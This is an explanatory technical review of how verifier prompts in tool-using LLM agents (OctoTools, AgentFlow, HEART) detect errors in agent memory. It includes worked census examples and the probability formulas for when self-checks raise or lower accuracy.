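# Self-verification in tool-using LLM agents: whether a verifier prompt catches errors in memory before the answer

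## What a tool-using agent keeps in memory and how errors get in

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can answer only from its training and what the user typed. An *agent* is an LLM running in a loop in which the model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as input for the next choice. Most of these actions are *tool calls*, structured requests to another program such as a search engine, database, calculator or web service.

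*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the *harness* as the software around the model that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its records and when the work may stop. One of those records is the *memory*, the stored account of actions and tool results from which the agent writes its answer.

Before answering, many agents make a separate model call, the *verifier*, which reads the question and the memory and judges whether the memory is complete and consistent enough to answer from. Whether this helps depends first on what the memory contains and how errors get into it.

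### What a memory holds

The simplest memory is a log. In *OctoTools* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each entry holds the chosen action, the command that carried it out and the result. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFlow, in which the last model call writes the answer from the question and the memory alone. Some agents also carry long-term memory from one task to the next, which *MemTrace* (2026) examines, but a verifier that decides whether to stop and answer judges the record of the current task.

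Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the older steps and the summary replaces them. Min and Chen (2026) point out in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* that the summary is then the agent's only record of those steps. They collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps as well as facts. The resulting summaries mix tool results with the summarising model's inferences, and the agent cannot tell them apart afterwards.

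The agent also cannot recover what the summary left out. *KVMem* (2026) explains why formally. Compaction loses information, so two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂), and a model that sees only the summary cannot tell which history produced it.

### Why the answer is no better than the record

For any fact the agent had to look up, the answering model depends on what is in memory. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, conclude that an answer can only be as good as the tool results behind it. A model may still answer correctly from wrong results if it happens to know the right figure from training or if two errors cancel out, but neither is reliable.

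According to Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, a tool result is accurate only if the input to the tool is accurate, the surrounding context is correct and sufficient, and the tool itself works. For the memory of that result to be accurate, the value must also be copied correctly. A model can still answer wrongly when its memory is correct, and *MemTrace* has a separate category, "response error", for cases in which the model had all the necessary evidence but gave a wrong answer.

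A bad entry does more harm when the memory doesn't hold the same fact elsewhere. In an experiment reported in *MemDoctor* (2026), distorted values in an agent's memory of a dialogue raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points over the control when no other evidence for the fact was available. The increase was 10 points when other records or stored images still supported the right answer. Of the wrong answers, 97% cited the distorted record.

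### Six kinds of memory error

Memory errors fall into six kinds: a missing fact, a value the agent miscopied or wrongly summarised from a correct source, a false tool result, a misread observation, a fabricated entry, and two entries that conflict.

A fact can be missing from an agent's memory because the agent never looked for it. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,243 failed runs of search agents into six categories by root cause, one of which was gaps in search coverage. An agent can also fail to store a fact it has seen. In the bookkeeping problems of *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), omitted transactions were the most common fault in the agents' memory files. A tool may also return incomplete data. Dip and colleagues asked 14 public research APIs (interfaces through which one program queries another) for more records per page than they allow,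 and six returned fewer than requested with no error message.

An agent can get a value wrong even when the source is correct. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) lists truncation and character-level errors among the ways agents corrupt long or structured values. Summaries can introduce subtler errors. In one task that Min and Chen describe, a user wanted to reply to a friend with the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded the next step as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that carried out a specific summary entry, and 22 of those 29 entries had no support in any earlier tool output. The sample is small and covers only one summariser and ten task scenarios.

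When a tool returns a false result, the agent copies it accurately into memory, and the error is the tool's. Suppose an agent queries a catalogue for the number of samples that meet two conditions, but the documentation slightly misnames one of the filters. The catalogue ignores that filter, counts everything that meets the other condition, and returns a well-formed number. Dip and colleagues triggered at least one silent fault of this general kind in 11 of 15 public research APIs, and the worst count was 691 times too large.

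In a misread observation, the tool's output is correct but the model misinterprets it. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a paper on legal agents, gives the example of a model reading a case date of 2018 as 2008. Such errors are common. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled the first error from which the agent did not recover in each of 170 failed runs. Misinterpreted tool output accounted for 20.5% of these errors in one of their four groups of tasks and about a third in each of the others.

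A fabricated entry has no source. One memory file in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* contained a payment with the note "sandwich", although the word appeared nowhere in the conversation and no real transaction matched the payer and amount. In the runs that Barke and colleagues labelled, invented information was the decisive error in 2.6% to 17.8% of failures, depending on the group. Their category also includes unjustified omissions.

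Conflicting entries differ from the other five kinds because the fault is a disagreement between two entries, either of which may look fine alone. Such conflicts arise easily. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues (2025) that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. Under the grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), sources conflict only if they contradict each other on a core fact, give significantly different figures or take opposing positions. Differences in detail or phrasing do not count. The instructions also include a label for an agent that blends conflicting sources into one conclusion without saying so.

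### Explicit failures and silent errors

Some failures produce an error message, such as when the service times out, the file is locked, or the database rejects the query. The message goes into the memory, where the model and any verifier can read it. A *silent error* is a wrong result that looks normal. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines such failures between agent and tool by three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the returned information is insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the limitation. Errors inside the memory can also be silent. *SemaClaw* (2026) notes that faulty summaries give no sign that they are wrong, compound as later steps build on them, and become impossible to undo once the original history is gone.

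Agents catch explicit tool errors much more often than plausible wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure probably overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault.

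Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, use the term *silent ingestion* for an agent accepting bad data without objecting when it first receives it, then building on it. In one of their cases, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the true total was $48,750. An agent that cannot open the file at all is more likely to report that it has no answer.

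### One question, four faulty memories

In this invented example, an agent must find by what percentage a city's population grew between two censuses. The city had 84,000 people at the first census and 96,600 at the second, so the right answer is (96,600 − 84,000) / 84,000, or 15%. Here are a sound memory and four faulty ones.

| State of the memory | First count | Second count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
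| Sound | 84,000 | 96,600 | 15% |
| First count missing | none | 96,600 | cannot be computed |
| Two sources disagree | 84,000 and 87,500 | 96,600 | 15% or 10.4% |
| Digits swapped in storage | 48,000 | 96,600 | 101% |
| Another city of the same name | 31,000 | 34,100 | 10% |

The missing count is the easiest fault to find, because the question requires two numbers and the memory contains only one. A *completeness check*, in which the verifier checks whether the memory covers every part of the question, is well suited to this fault.

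A *consistency check*, which looks for entries that contradict one another, can also detect the disagreement using memory alone, because there are two figures for the same city in the same year. But the agent has to look outside its memory to find out which figure is right. The figures may differ because one source counts the suburbs.

The swapped digits are harder to catch. Both counts are present, no entry contradicts another, and the arithmetic is correct. The only clue is that 101% is a lot of growth for one city between censuses. That clue comes from general knowledge, since the memory contains nothing to compare 48,000 with, and it is weak because some cities do double in size. It also depends on the particular error. If the agent had stored 81,000 instead, the answer would have been 19%, which would not look suspicious. Comparing the agent's note with the original tool result would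 expose the error, but only if the harness has kept that result rather than replacing it with a summary.

The memory about the wrong city shows no sign of the error, because it is complete and consistent, and 10% is an ordinary growth rate. In *Time and Space*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem in personal records, where "mom" may mean the user's mother or mother-in-law. They argue that once a system has recorded the wrong link, it is indistinguishable from a correct one, and they propose keeping both candidates until another record separates them. A name and two numbers are not enough to tell which city the memory describes, though a stored county or region might have been.

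### Intrinsic and grounded checks

The last two memories show why it matters what information a verifier has. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *intrinsic self-correction* for a model that revises its own output without external feedback. The distinction remains central to more recent work because, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes, an improvement that relies on external feedback does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. A *grounded check* compares a result with something outside the draft, such as a source record or an executed test. A verifier that rereads the memory and finds 101% suspicious is making an intrinsic check, and it would have to reopen the census page to make a grounded one.

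Comparing a draft answer with the tool results in memory is a grounded check of the answer, because those results lie outside it, but it does not check the results themselves. In the revenue case, re-adding the returned rows still gives 32,000 dollars, and only a fresh look at the file can show that half the rows are missing. Dip and colleagues get this kind of fresh evidence by sending the API further queries. If a catalogue holds 300 liver samples, the counts of human and non-human samples must add up to 300. An API that ignores the "human" filter will return 300 for the human samples alone, and the two counts will not add up to 300.

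Whether the verifier notices the error and whether noticing it improves the answer are separate questions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) makes the same distinction between verification, which ends in a verdict, and correction, a later step in which the model has to produce something better. A verifier that spots the two census figures has not yet chosen between them, and the agent may still pick 87,500 or ignore the warning. When Dip and colleagues showed a reviewing model the results of their extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with a faulty count and 13.9% of the runs without one. In 77.4% of the flagged runs, the agent reported the flagged count anyway.

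## How the verifier step works: prompt, inputs and stop decision

Lu and colleagues published the full text of every prompt in OctoTools, so readers can see exactly what its verifier receives and what happens to its verdict. Several of the same researchers later worked on AgentFlow, which uses a very similar loop that Li and colleagues describe in mathematical notation. Both systems ran mostly on models that are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their results are limited evidence about current agents, but the mechanism is the same for any model.

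### The loop in OctoTools

An OctoTools run starts with *query analysis*. The model reads the question, any accompanying image and a description of each available tool. It then writes a short plan covering the question's goal, the skills and tools required, and what could go wrong. The tool descriptions, which Lu and colleagues call *tool cards*, list inputs and outputs and may include the developer's warnings. On the image captioner's card, for example, the developer warns of mistakes in complex scenes and suggests using other tools to verify the output.

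The system then repeats four steps:

1. *Action.* The model picks one tool and writes a sub-goal for it. Its prompt contains the question, the plan, the tool cards, the memory and the number of steps left.
2. *Command.* A separate model call turns the sub-goal into Python code that runs the tool.
3. *Execution.* Ordinary software runs the code and adds the tool's name, the sub-goal, the command and the result to the memory.
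4. *Verification.* Another model call, the *context verifier*, reads the memory and decides whether the system should take another action or stop.

After the verifier returns a stop decision, a *solution summarizer* writes the answer from the question and the memory. The loop also ends when it reaches a step or time limit, and the summarizer then writes an answer from whatever the memory contains. Lu and colleagues set these limits at ten steps and 300 seconds when they compared OctoTools with other agent systems.

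All model calls in the main experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the verifier and the planner were the same model with different prompts.

### What the verifier reads and returns

The verifier's prompt contains the question, information about any image, the list of tools, the tool cards, the initial plan and the memory. It omits the number of steps left, which the action prompt includes, and the verifier's own earlier verdicts.

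After some general instructions to review all this material, the prompt lists five points that the model must address explicitly:

- *Completeness*: does the memory address every aspect of the question, and if not, which parts remain unanswered?
- *Unused tools*: could a tool that the agent has not used provide more relevant information?
- *Inconsistencies*: do any entries contradict one another, and how might the agent resolve the contradiction?
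- *Verification needs*: does any information need further checking because of a tool's limitations?
- *Ambiguities*: are any results unclear, and could another tool clarify them?

The first point is the completeness check and the third is the consistency check. The other three are mostly about whether to call another tool. None of the five is an instruction to redo a calculation or compare an entry with the page it came from. The verifier also cannot call tools, so checking a tool result against outside evidence has to wait until the next action.

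The model returns a written analysis and a *stop signal*, which is "True" if the system should stop and write the answer and "False" if it should use more tools. Two details of the wording favour stopping. The response format describes the analysis as an account of "why the memory is sufficient", with no matching phrase for an insufficient memory. The prompt also includes this rule: "If ONLY manual verification without tools is needed, choose 'True'." The rule is reasonable in an automated loop, because another round would be wasted if no tool could settle the doubt, but it means that "True" can follow either an analysis that finds the memory sound or one that calls for a person to check it. The point about unused tools favours continuing, since there is nearly always some tool left to try. Lu and colleagues did not test alternative wordings, so the net effect is unknown.

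### Counting baseballs

Lu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a picture of baseballs in buckets, where the task is to count the baseballs. The correct answer is 20, but GPT-4o on its own answered 19.

The initial plan named two tools, an image captioner and an object detector. The captioner ran first and reported four blue buckets with five baseballs in each. The memory now held enough information to answer the question, and the verifier's output included the correct total of 20. But the verdict was to continue, because the task supposedly required the object detector to confirm the count. The question didn't require this. The detector appeared only in the plan, which the verifier treated as part of the task.

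The detector then found 20 baseballs. The verifier recorded that the two tools agreed, that it found no inconsistencies or ambiguities, and that the system could stop.

This example shows the verifier at its most useful. The verifier delayed the answer until a different vision model had counted again from the image, which gave a grounded check of the first count. But the example does not show that the verifier was necessary, because the plan already included the detector and the caption was already right.

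The published record of this run also contains a small copying error. The caption in memory places three buckets in the top row and one at the bottom left, but the action step's restatement of it for the detector places two in each row. At least one of these descriptions is wrong. The error made no difference here because the count doesn't depend on the layout, but a census figure could change between steps in the same way.

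### The five points applied to the city memories

The table uses a question about a city's population growth to show which errors the five points can catch. For each of four faulty memories, it lists the point most likely to expose the error and what another round of tool use could add.

| Faulty memory | Point most likely to expose it | What another round could add |
|---|---|---|
| First count missing | Completeness | The missing figure |
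| Two sources disagree | Inconsistencies | A third source that supports one of the figures |
| Digits swapped in storage | Verification needs, if 101% growth looks suspicious | A fresh copy of the first count |
| Another city of the same name | Ambiguities, if the model knows there are two such cities | Counts for the right city |

Only the missing count is straightforward to repair, because the agent can search for it and the new entry completes the memory.

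The prompt includes an instruction for the verifier to suggest a way to resolve conflicts between sources. For example, if one source gives 84,000 and another gives 87,500, the agent might find a third that also gives 84,000. The memory then contains 84,000 twice and 87,500 once, and the summarizer still has to choose between them. If the third source copied its figure from the first, their agreement is little evidence that 84,000 is correct.

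OctoTools stores tool commands and results in full, which can help catch the swapped digits. If the census search returned 84,000 and the agent then typed 48,000 into a calculation, the memory would contain both numbers, and a careful consistency check could find the mismatch. The fourth point helps less because it covers errors caused by a tool's limitations, and the agent made this error.

The wrong city is still the hardest error to catch. A model that knows of two cities with that name might point out the ambiguity, but nothing in the memory would prompt it to. The tool cards could help if a developer had warned in them that the search tool confuses places with the same name. But a tool card can cover only faults the developer knew about, so it would not have covered the catalogue that silently ignored a misnamed filter.

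### What happens after the verdict

The verifier in OctoTools can send the system back for more tool use, but it cannot correct or delete a memory entry, because execution only adds to the memory. If the verifier identifies an entry as false, the entry stays there, and later steps have to detect the error again to avoid using it.

Neither the action prompt nor the summarizer's prompt includes the verifier's analysis, which may explain what is wrong and which tool would fix it. The memory printed for the baseball run also omits it, containing only tools, sub-goals, commands and results. Judging by the published prompts, the stop signal is the only part of the verifier's output that affects the rest of the run.

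In another of the paper's examples, the question was which organ appears on the left side of a medical scan, and the correct answer was the lung. A zoom tool first identified the image as a chest scan, but the captioner then described the enlarged section as a human brain. The verifier caught the contradiction and recommended using a general-purpose tool to resolve it. The agent called that tool but stated the false entry as fact in its command, asking for the organ on the left "considering it is a cross-sectional view of the human brain". The tool's output contradicted this premise and identified the chest, and the final answer was correct.

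The rule about manual verification applied in the same run. In its last verdict, the verifier recommended that a medical expert confirm the result, found that no further tool was needed and stopped the loop. The answer called the organ "likely the right lung" and did not mention an expert, so a user would not know about the recommendation.

The verifier did better on an arithmetic puzzle that asked for an expression equal to 24 using the numbers 1, 1, 6 and 9. The agent's first two programs both printed −0.75, and the verifier rejected both results because the question gives the required value. After the second failure, it recommended switching to the general-purpose tool. Despite this advice, the agent stayed with the code tool and solved the puzzle by writing a program that searched possible expressions and found (1 + 1) × 9 + 6.

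Sometimes the stop signal does not match the analysis before it. On a question about logical fallacies, the verifier wrote that the memory did not fully address the question and that the correct option "remains unidentified". It then called the memory sufficient, because a tool had supplied a plausible answer, and stopped. The agent chose option C, which fits the definition its search had returned, although the paper lists E as the correct answer. The listed answer may well be a mistake, since E describes a different fallacy, but the verifier's stated reasons did not support stopping in either case.

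No step in the loop checks the final answer. In a puzzle about kiwis rotting in a grid, the verifier stopped the run after a single caption that described the starting position. The summarizer then worked out how the rot would spread and correctly answered four minutes, with no further check. If the agent in the census example collected both counts and left the percentage to the summarizer, an arithmetic mistake would also go unchecked.

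If the verifier wrongly continues, the system takes another step, whose result may help, do nothing or introduce an error, whereas a wrong stop ends the run and the summarizer writes from a faulty memory.

### The same loop in AgentFlow

Li and colleagues define the loop with a question q, a set of tools K and a memory Mₜ that exists at the start of turn t. Each turn has four parts:

- The planner chooses an action: aₜ ~ π(a | q, K, Mₜ).
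- The executor runs the tool and obtains a result: eₜ ~ E(e | aₜ, K).
- The verifier returns a signal: vₜ ~ V(v | q, eₜ, Mₜ).
- The system updates the memory: Mₜ₊₁ = f(Mₜ, aₜ, eₜ, vₜ).

The symbol "~" means that a value is sampled from a probability distribution, so the same question and memory could in principle receive different verdicts on different runs. The signal v is 0 or 1. The loop continues while v = 0 and ends when v = 1 or the system reaches its turn limit. A generator then writes the answer o from the question q and the memory M_T, where T is the last turn: o ~ G(o | q, M_T).

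Taken literally, the last formula omits the final tool result, because M_T is the memory before turn T. The paper's example memory includes the final turn, so this is probably a notation error.

The verifier uses one signal to indicate both whether the latest result is valid and whether the memory as a whole is sufficient. A zero could mean that the last tool call failed, or that it worked but the agent needs more information. The update function f handles both cases the same way, recording the new result with details such as the turn number and any error signals. Its description does not mention removing earlier entries.

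The AgentFlow prompt is shorter than the OctoTools prompt but largely similar in content. The model must check for unanswered parts of the question, contradictions, unused tools, and information that is ambiguous or "potentially hallucinated". The output instructions are more balanced, requiring the model either to explain why the memory is sufficient or to state what is missing and suggest a tool. They omit the OctoTools rule to stop when only manual verification remains. The model must end its response with a fixed phrase for either stopping or continuing, and software searches the text for that phrase.

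AgentFlow also keeps the verifier's reasoning. Each turn in the example memory has a field called "Verification Status" with a short review and the verdict. The prompts for the planner and the generator both include the actions from memory, so a warning can reach them. They may not act on it, because neither prompt has instructions for handling doubts the verifier has raised.

Li and colleagues trained only the planner. In their main experiments, the planner, executor, verifier and generator all started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. During training, GPT-4o judged whether each final answer was correct, and every planner action in a run received the same reward of 1 or 0. The planner could therefore learn to work with this particular verifier, whose weights stayed fixed even when it missed an error. On six benchmarks, the trained planner raised average accuracy by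 17.2 percentage points over the untrained one, a gain that cannot have come from a better verifier.

### What the step counts and failure analyses show

With GPT-4o and a ten-step limit, OctoTools used an average of 2.56 steps per question across 16 benchmarks. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier often stops early on simpler questions. The verifier ended most runs before the limit, but the average does not show whether the memory was sound at that point, and stopping early is harmful if it wasn't.

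The average number of steps also varied with the model, from 2.29 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 4.10 for Grok-2 Vision. Changing the model changed both the planner and the verifier, so the difference could come from a planner that needs more steps, a stricter verifier, or both.

Together, the step counts and accuracy figures give a rough minimum for how often the verifier stopped before a wrong answer. Suppose the average run takes m turns under a limit of L, and a share p of runs reaches the limit. Every other run takes at least one turn, so m is at least pL + (1 − p), and p is therefore at most (m − 1)/(L − 1).

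AgentFlow averaged 1.90 turns under a ten-turn limit on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Each run takes at least one turn, so at most 10% of runs (0.90/9) reached the limit, and the verifier stopped at least 90% earlier. Li and colleagues report a best accuracy of 40% for AgentFlow on these problems. Even if every run that reached the limit was wrong, at least half of all runs gave a wrong answer after the verifier stopped them.

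The same calculation for the game of 24, with an average of 2.67 turns and 53% accuracy, gives at least 28%. This is more surprising because anyone can check a proposed expression by working it out. The estimates assume the turn counts and accuracies come from comparable runs. The generator may also have introduced some of the errors after the verifier approved a sound memory. Still, a stop signal from this 7-billion-parameter verifier was weak evidence of a correct answer. A current model would probably do better, but these papers cannot show by how much.

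Neither paper reports a direct test of the verifier, which would run the same agent with and without it. Lu and colleagues varied the step limit, the set of tools and the underlying model, and made tools fail at random. Li and colleagues varied the planner's training, the model size, the turn limit and the quality of the tools.

OctoTools comes closest to such a test with a version whose only tool was another call to GPT-4o. This version averaged 53.4% across the 16 benchmarks, compared with 49.2% when GPT-4o answered directly and 50.8% when it was told to think step by step. The loop therefore helped somewhat even without outside tools, but it adds a plan, repeated attempts and a verifier, and any of these could account for the improvement. Both papers found that accuracy tended to rise with a higher step limit. This suggests that some runs benefited from continuing, but it doesn't show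 that the verifier picked the right runs to continue.

The analysis of OctoTools's failures has a similar gap. Lu and colleagues examined 200 failed cases and assigned them to these categories, with some cases in more than one:

| Cause of failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Weak or incapable tools | 65.0% |
| Poor choice of individual steps | 45.0% |
| Poor overall plan | 32.5% |
| Tool execution errors | 18.0% |
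| Incorrect summary of the solution | 6.0% |
| Invalid tool command | 1.5% |

The error categories don't include a verifier that approved a bad memory. If a weak tool returned a false result and the verifier approved it, the case would count only as a tool failure. This is a sensible way to record where an error began, but it doesn't show how many errors the verifier had a chance to catch. The verifier couldn't have caught the mistakes in the 6% with an incorrect summary, because they happened after it had finished.

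### Checking each tool call separately

The verifiers in OctoTools and AgentFlow run after every tool call, but each time they judge the memory as a whole. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, present a system called HEART whose verifier judges one call at a time. It receives the result of the call, the step of the plan that the call was meant to carry out, and the tool's schema, which is a formal description of its inputs and outputs. It then applies four criteria:

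- *Task completion*: does the result achieve what the step set out to do?
- *Argument consistency*: do the inputs match the user's intention and the schema?
- *Execution validity*: did the tool run without errors and return output of the expected form?
- *Constraint satisfaction*: did the call respect limits such as access permissions and business rules?

The result must meet all four before the system moves to the next step. If it fails any of them, the verifier writes a diagnosis, such as an argument of the wrong type, and the planner uses it to make a new plan. Unlike the analysis in OctoTools, the diagnosis goes directly to the component that can act on it. If HEART uses up its allowance of new plans, which Jin and colleagues set at three, it returns a failure report instead of an answer.

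A verifier that checks single calls will miss different errors in the census example. If the plan includes a search for the first count and the search finds nothing, the result fails on task completion. If the plan omits that search, the verifier has no call to check and misses the gap. It also cannot detect that two sources disagree, because it reads one result at a time. It would also miss an 84,000 miscopied as 48,000 into a calculation, because its inputs don't include the original search result.

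The verifier is most likely to catch the wrong city. If the step calls for a city in a particular state and the result names a different state, comparing the two exposes the error. But if neither mentions a state, the result passes. The prompt also forbids the verifier from speculating about failures unless the result or the schema offers evidence of them. This should reduce false alarms, but also let through errors that leave no trace in a single result. The catalogue count that ignored a filter would probably pass too.

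The criterion on argument consistency requires the verifier to compare the inputs with the user's original intention, but the verifier does not receive the user's question and has to infer the intention from the plan. If the planner misread the question, a call that correctly carries out the mistaken plan will pass the check.

When Jin and colleagues removed HEART's verifier, the share of tasks it passed on ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that use real-world APIs, fell from 75.1% to 47.6%. But this also removed the new plans that the verifier's verdicts trigger, and a version with no re-planning had the same scores on every measure reported. The pass rate rose with each additional plan allowed, to 51.4% with one, 65.9% with two and 75.1% with three. The 27.5-point drop is therefore the combined effect of losing verification and re-planning. To isolate the effect of the verdicts, Jin and colleagues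 would have needed a version that made the same number of new plans without them.

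## When a check raises accuracy: the probabilities

HEART's results combine the effects of detecting an error and acting on it. If we treat detection and repair as separate probabilities, we can work out when a check helps, when it does harm, and how far to trust a result that passes.

### Accuracy after one check

Let p be the share of results that are correct before the check. Four more rates describe what happens next:

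- The *detection rate* d is the share of wrong results that the check flags.
- The *repair rate* r is the share of those flagged errors that end up fixed.
- The *false alarm rate* f is the share of correct results that the check flags.
- The *break rate* b is the share of those wrongly flagged results that end up wrong.

Suppose the agent leaves every result that passes as it is. A correct result then goes wrong only if the check flags it and the agent breaks it, which has probability f·b. A wrong result becomes correct only if the check flags it and the agent repairs it, which has probability d·r. Adding the correct results that survive to the wrong ones that the agent fixes gives

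accuracy after the check = p(1 − f·b) + (1 − p)·d·r.

This identity is just arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any set of results in which all five rates have been counted. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity in terms of errors. Its check compares claims in a model's answer with chemistry databases and gives the model the database value whenever a claim fails. Without the check, 22% of the models' molecular formulas were wrong. The check detected 82% of these errors and the models repaired 97% of those detected, which predicts a remaining error rate of 4.5% if no correct formula is changed to a wrong one. The observed rate was 4%.

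Because the formula multiplies d by r, a low value of either removes most of the benefit. One model in that study, Qwen3-235B, got 59% of formation energies (a measure of a compound's stability) wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve. But the check caught none of the 57 errors it could have caught during the runs, and accuracy did not improve. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested the opposite case by telling five models whether their first answer was right, which amounts to perfect detection with no false alarms. This raised accuracy by only 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points over ordinary self-reflection, even though the questions had four options and a model that dropped a wrong answer and guessed among the other three would fix about a third of its errors.

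### The break-even point

A check leaves accuracy unchanged when the results it fixes equal the results it breaks:

(1 − p)·d·r = p·f·b.

Solving for p gives a break-even accuracy of d·r / (d·r + f·b). The check raises accuracy when p is below this value and lowers it when p is above.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values for agents that work in a command line, which round to d = 0.61, r = 0.49 and f = 0.10. Those agents can run commands to test their work, so a verifier that only reads a memory may well detect fewer errors. The study gives no break rate, so b = 0.5 is an assumption. With these numbers, the check fixes about 30% of wrong results and breaks 5% of correct ones, and break-even is near p = 0.86. An agent that is right 60% of the time would improve to 69%, but one that is right 95% of the time would fall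 to about 92%.

Break-even depends heavily on the assumed break rate. It would rise to 0.97 if agents broke only a tenth of the correct results they wrongly flagged, and drop to 0.75 if they broke all of them.

A more accurate agent has fewer errors to fix and more correct results to break. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that, to keep accuracy from falling at 75%, a check must fix wrong results at three times the rate at which it breaks correct ones. At 95% accuracy the ratio is 19, so a check that breaks 5% of correct results would have to fix 95% of the errors.

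Two results in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) show how much starting accuracy matters. When asked to revise, Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions each fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model also changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because it had started at 17%. The larger model did so with only 5.4% of its correct answers, but it had started at 89%, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

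Checks don't necessarily hurt strong agents, because the rates can change along with the agent. Some evidence suggests that strong models' errors are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker models fixed 27% and 29%. Li's explanation is that the stronger model made fewer arithmetic slips, so most of its remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem. However, the 16.7% is five errors out of 30, and all three models are old.

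The break rate can fall as well, and for strong agents this is probably the more important change. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) found that models avoided losing accuracy only if revision turned fewer than about 0.5% of correct answers into wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points and GPT-5 lost accuracy. If an agent is 95% accurate and a check breaks 0.5% of its correct answers, the check needs to fix only about 10% of the errors to break even. When Liu and Meng changed GPT-4o-mini's prompt so that it had to verify before revising, the share of correct answers it broke fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2.

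### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier formal treatment, leaves out the flag and splits self-correction into the probability of keeping a right answer (1 − f·b in the notation above) and the probability of fixing a wrong one (d·r). This shorter form suits a model that simply answers again, because the model may change an answer without having judged it wrong. In Li's results, for example, Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of its errors when asked for a verdict but fixed 29% when asked to revise. Detection and repair rates from separate prompts like these cannot be used in the five-rate formula.

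A prompt that raises one of the two probabilities tends to lower the other. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and averaged the results over three benchmarks. The plain prompt, which repeated the question, kept 90.9% of right answers and fixed 29.3% of wrong ones. A prompt to look for errors fixed 48.7% of wrong answers but kept only 67.8% of right ones. With those averages, the break-even accuracy is about 0.76 for the plain prompt and 0.60 for the critical one. So a more critical verifier prompt can fix more errors and still be the worse choice for all but weak agents.

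Accuracy before and after a check is not enough to calculate the probability that the check fixes a wrong answer or the probability that it makes a correct one wrong. Reitich reanalysed a result from Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after revising. The model could have made eight correct answers wrong and fixed none of its errors, or made 17 wrong and fixed all nine errors. The difference matters to anyone building on the model, and finding out which happened requires a record of individual answers before and after revision.

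The rates also depend on what the model receives. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when given only the task and the program, and 100 when also given material written by another model. A designer who gives the verifier more context should measure the rates again.

### How far to trust a pass

An agent that stops on a pass needs to know how often passed results are correct. This is *pass reliability*, and Bayes' rule gives it as the correct results that pass divided by all results that pass:

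pass reliability = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

With the same rates, 90% of correct results and 39% of wrong ones pass. If an agent with p = 0.31 produces 1,000 results, 279 of the 310 correct results pass, and so do 269 of the 690 wrong ones. A result that passes therefore has about a 51% chance of being correct. For an agent with p = 0.80, 720 correct results and 78 wrong ones pass, which raises that chance to about 90%.

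In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) writes the rule in terms of odds, the number of correct results per wrong one. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.39, or about 2.3, whatever they were before. The verifier is equally informative in both cases, and most of the difference between 51% and 90% comes from the agent.

The same rates give the share of flagged results that are wrong. The last column again assumes r = 0.49 and b = 0.5.

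| Accuracy before the check | Passed results that are correct | Flagged results that are wrong | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 51% | 93% | +19.1 |
| 60% | 78% | 80% | +9.0 |
| 80% | 90% | 60% | +2.0 |
| 90% | 95% | 40% | −1.5 |
| 95% | 98% | 24% | −3.3 |

At 95% accuracy, three out of four flags are false alarms, so an agent that rewrites its answer after every flag will mostly rewrite correct answers. It would do better to fetch more evidence after a flag, which is likely to break fewer correct answers.

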